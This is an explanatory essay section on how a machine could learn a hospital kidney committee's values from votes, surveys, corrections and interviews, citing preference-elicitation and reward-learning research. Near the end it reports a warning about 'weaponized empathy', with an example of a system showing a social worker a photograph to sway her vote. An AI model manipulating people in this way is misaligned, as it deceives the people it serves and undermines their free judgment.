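The rail study probably had this problem. An hour of business travel was worth about 1,500 yen according to people's actual trips, 400 according to the survey and 560 in the joint model. Morikawa and colleagues report enough about model fit to run the test, which rejects shared weights (p < .01). But the survey model used only the answers of bus and car travellers, so the two sets of evidence may differ because they cover different groups of people. The test also treats every answer as independent, although most of these travellers answered several questions.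 *Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular version of joint estimation for making the same assumption.

Bhat and Castelar use a more flexible model in which weights vary between people and a person's stated answers can depend on what they have chosen. That would matter if a committee member had just voted for Daniel and filled in the form to be consistent with that vote.

A newer method, described in *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025), uses people's answers only to sort them into types and doesn't assume shared weights. Suppose one job-seeker says there is a 90% chance she would accept any of the jobs described, and another says 90% for the well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest. Both may be exaggerating, but they care about pay to different degrees. Researchers can then compare the actual choices of people who gave similar answers.

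Méango and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a study of Americans approaching retirement. In 2016, people under 65 estimated their chances of working two years later if their health was good and if it was poor, and a 2018 survey recorded what happened. Their estimates implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect in their actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller effect. The method assumes that whatever makes people choose differently also shows in their answers. Applying it to committees would need members of many committees, because seven people are too few to sort into types.

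### Votes, corrections and statements as one kind of evidence

The computer scientists Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make a more general proposal in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat nearly everything a person does around a machine as a noisily rational choice that gives evidence about a single underlying reward. To interpret an action, the learner lists what the person could have done instead, then translates each option into behaviour by the machine, a step called "grounding". If someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to leave it running, so the person probably preferred the robot stopping to whatever it was about to do.

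A learner can interpret words the same way. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but anyone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can work this out by considering the other instructions the person might have given.

For the kidney committee, a vote is a choice among the available patients, and a correction is the chair's decision to overrule the machine's recommendation. A statement such as "Waiting time should come first" is a choice among the things a member could have said. For each possible reward, the learner calculates how probable each piece of evidence would be, using a separate reliability for each kind of evidence, and multiplies these probabilities. In this basic form, the method has no equivalent of Q. If a member states a norm and votes against it, the learner looks for a compromise between the two.

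The weak point is translating words into values. Suppose the learner is considering two norms a member might hold. The first always puts the patient who has waited longest first, while the second does so only among patients fit enough to benefit. The learner starts by treating the two norms as equally likely. It then sees three votes, each twice as likely under the second norm, and becomes 89% confident in that norm.

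The member then says, "Waiting time should come first." People who hold either norm might say this, so the learner's confidence shouldn't change. But if the learner assumes that someone with the strict rule is nine times as likely to say it, its confidence in the second norm falls to 47%. If the member repeats the remark and the learner counts it as new evidence, its confidence falls to 9%. The learner would then apply the strict rule to frail patients, whom the member never had in mind.

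### How much damage a wrong assumption does

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a wrong model of people could learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Later work supports this warning. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that misunderstanding how people err did much more damage than the errors themselves. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the learner mistakes a good choice for the worst possible one and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. An observer could make this mistake if she didn't know that the most suitable patient had become too ill for surgery that morning.

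*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in a model of how people choose can cause a large error in the reward inferred from their choices. But it identifies conditions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the model error, and in its experiments more accurate models of people consistently led to more accurate rewards.

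When it is unclear how reliable people are, the learner should assume a lower level of reliability. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating reliability made the learner overconfident and could badly distort the reward it learned, while underestimating it did much less harm. They measured reliability by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursued it. The hospital could do the same by asking members to apply a written rule to some sample files. That would measure how often they make mistakes, but not how inconsistent they are when they have to judge for themselves.

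A machine that learns from people's choices also shouldn't assume that they are trying to teach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes research by Milli and Dragan, which found that a learner does worse if it wrongly assumes people are teaching than if it wrongly assumes they are just doing the task. Committee members vote to allocate a kidney, so a machine shouldn't treat their votes as lessons.

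### Choosing the next question

In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. After someone has answered 20 questions about kidney patients, for example, it might choose the 21st to fill the remaining gaps. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated people whose weights they knew. They compared choosing pairs of patients at random with two adaptive methods. One chose pairs that the current model scored as nearly tied, and the other chose pairs whose answers were expected to be most informative.

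As long as a simulated person kept the same weights and used a weighted sum, both adaptive methods beat random questions. They ran into trouble when one of these conditions failed:

| What the simulated person did | How the adaptive methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed her weights, with five features | The second method usually recovered and did better, often within 10 to 20 questions |
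| Changed her weights after 20 or 30 questions, with ten features | Often no better, and sometimes worse |
| Used if-then rules, such as an age cutoff | Little or no better, and sometimes worse with few features |
| Considered features missing from the descriptions | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Answered inconsistently on close calls | The second method still did better |
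| Used slightly different weights each time | Better only if the variation was small |

An adaptive method chooses each question using a model of how the person decides, fitted to their earlier answers. If the model is wrong, the method keeps choosing questions that would be useful only if the model were right. The model may well be wrong about real people, as the rules of thumb in the kidney interviews suggest. Adaptive questions also tend to concentrate on close calls, where people's answers are least stable.

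The simulations don't show how often the method would fail with real people. A cautious researcher could start with random pairs and keep including some throughout. If choosing questions adaptively doesn't improve predictions for the random pairs, she should stop asking adaptive questions and reconsider the model.

A program can also choose what kind of evidence to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on how reliable people are, because comparisons reveal more when people make many mistakes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections, because comparisons can pair situations with different starting points. A questionnaire can likewise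 have people compare two patients who would never match the same kidney.

General statements may be useful too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving. Descriptions, which rate a whole group of similar situations at once, generally worked best. But a program generated them from the true reward, so nobody had to interpret what a person means by a statement like "waiting time should come first".

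### A sequence for the hospital

The hospital could begin with a broad questionnaire. It would first ask members which features should count, then who *should* get the kidney in a range of common and rare cases, and why. Some pairs would appear more than once to measure how much each member's answers vary.

Next, an observer would record real votes and which patients were available for each one, and have each member write down a reason before moving to the next file. She could then fit the joint model and check which weights are the same for the votes and the answers. Where the weights match, she would have little need to question anyone further.

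Interviews would concentrate on cases where votes and answers differ by more than the members' usual wavering, because only the members can help her decide what belongs in Q. They would also concentrate on new cases, which either have a feature that nobody has judged or aren't settled by the priorities drawn from earlier reasons. The machine should refer such cases to the committee until the members have answered.

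Dutch research offers some support for questioning people about conflicts between their choices and their reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices. The two could conflict, for example if someone supported a policy that others linked to sustainability but mentioned only its economic benefits. In such cases, the researchers gave priority to the explanations, and the resulting estimates of people's values agreed better with those of human evaluators. This method relies heavily on explanations, even though people can fluently defend answers they never gave.

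Liscio and colleagues also had a program select first the people whose explanations differed most from their choices. This worked about as well as standard ways of selecting people. The test used existing labels for the explanations instead of going back to the participants, so it couldn't show what a conversation with them would have revealed.

Interviews should focus on particular decisions. The 2026 study *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* compared 46 adults' interviews with their answers to 25 dilemmas, and concluded that the interviews revealed people's traits but not how they decide. Asking a surgeon about Harold for ten minutes would probably help the machine more than asking about the surgeon's life for an hour.

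Some recent systems give one source priority over another. *Modeling User Behavior from Adaptive Surveys with Supplemental Context* (2025) presents LANTERN, which treats survey answers as the main evidence and adds other information about a person when it is relevant to those answers. This design is reasonable for predicting what people will do or buy, but the hospital couldn't always follow the same source, because which one to follow depends on why they disagree.

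The table compares the methods on the five criteria set out at the start.

| Criterion | Questionnaire | Watching only | Observation and questioning | The sequence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Any that someone can describe | Only those that arise | Those that arise, plus variations on them | Both, though rare cases depend on answers alone |
| Fidelity to conduct | Uncertain, especially for individuals | High, unless being watched changes the votes | High, but questions may change later votes | High for common cases |
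| Normative authority | Fairly good if it asks what is right | Weak, because votes include lapses and habits | Better, because members can disown a vote | Best, if someone investigates the conflicts |
| Completeness of reasons | Depends on the questions | None recorded | Good if the questions come promptly | Good for the cases that need it |
| Cost | Low per answer | High, and slow | Highest per decision | High at first, then lower |

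### Cost, consent and privacy

Each questionnaire answer costs little, but people drop out. In the follow-up to the kidney questionnaires, Keswani and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and only 132 of those completed all five sessions. Writing down reasons would take each committee member only 20 minutes a year, if each reason takes 30 seconds and the committee allocates 40 kidneys a year. The observer's time and the interviews are the main expenses, so it makes sense to save interviews for conflicts and new cases.

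Committee members can agree to take part, though they may find it hard to refuse if their employer asks. Patients are affected too, because an observer would read their files and hear the committee discuss their families. The hospital would need a legal basis for using that information, and should remove whatever the learner doesn't need. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare combination of features can identify a patient.

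Members' old emails could also provide evidence of their values, but a hospital should ask them before using it. *Value Faces* (2026) shows how language models can now find such evidence in messages and other traces that people left for different purposes. That system shows people their own patterns so that they can reflect on them. A hospital that used the same technique to model its staff without asking would be using their words for something they hadn't agreed to.

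In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people message a chatbot for a month, then compared the values an AI inferred from the chats with the participants' answers to a values questionnaire. The two matched moderately well overall, but the AI overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them. For example, a system that had detected the social worker's tendency to give in to photographs could show her one to win her vote.

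Anonymity would protect the members, but if nobody can match a member's form to her votes, the observer can't ask her why they differ. Méango and colleagues' method still works with unmatched data, though it then gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. In a committee of seven, colleagues could probably guess who wrote what anyway. A researcher outside the hospital could hold the key that links forms to votes, and give the hospital only the norms that the members have agreed to share.
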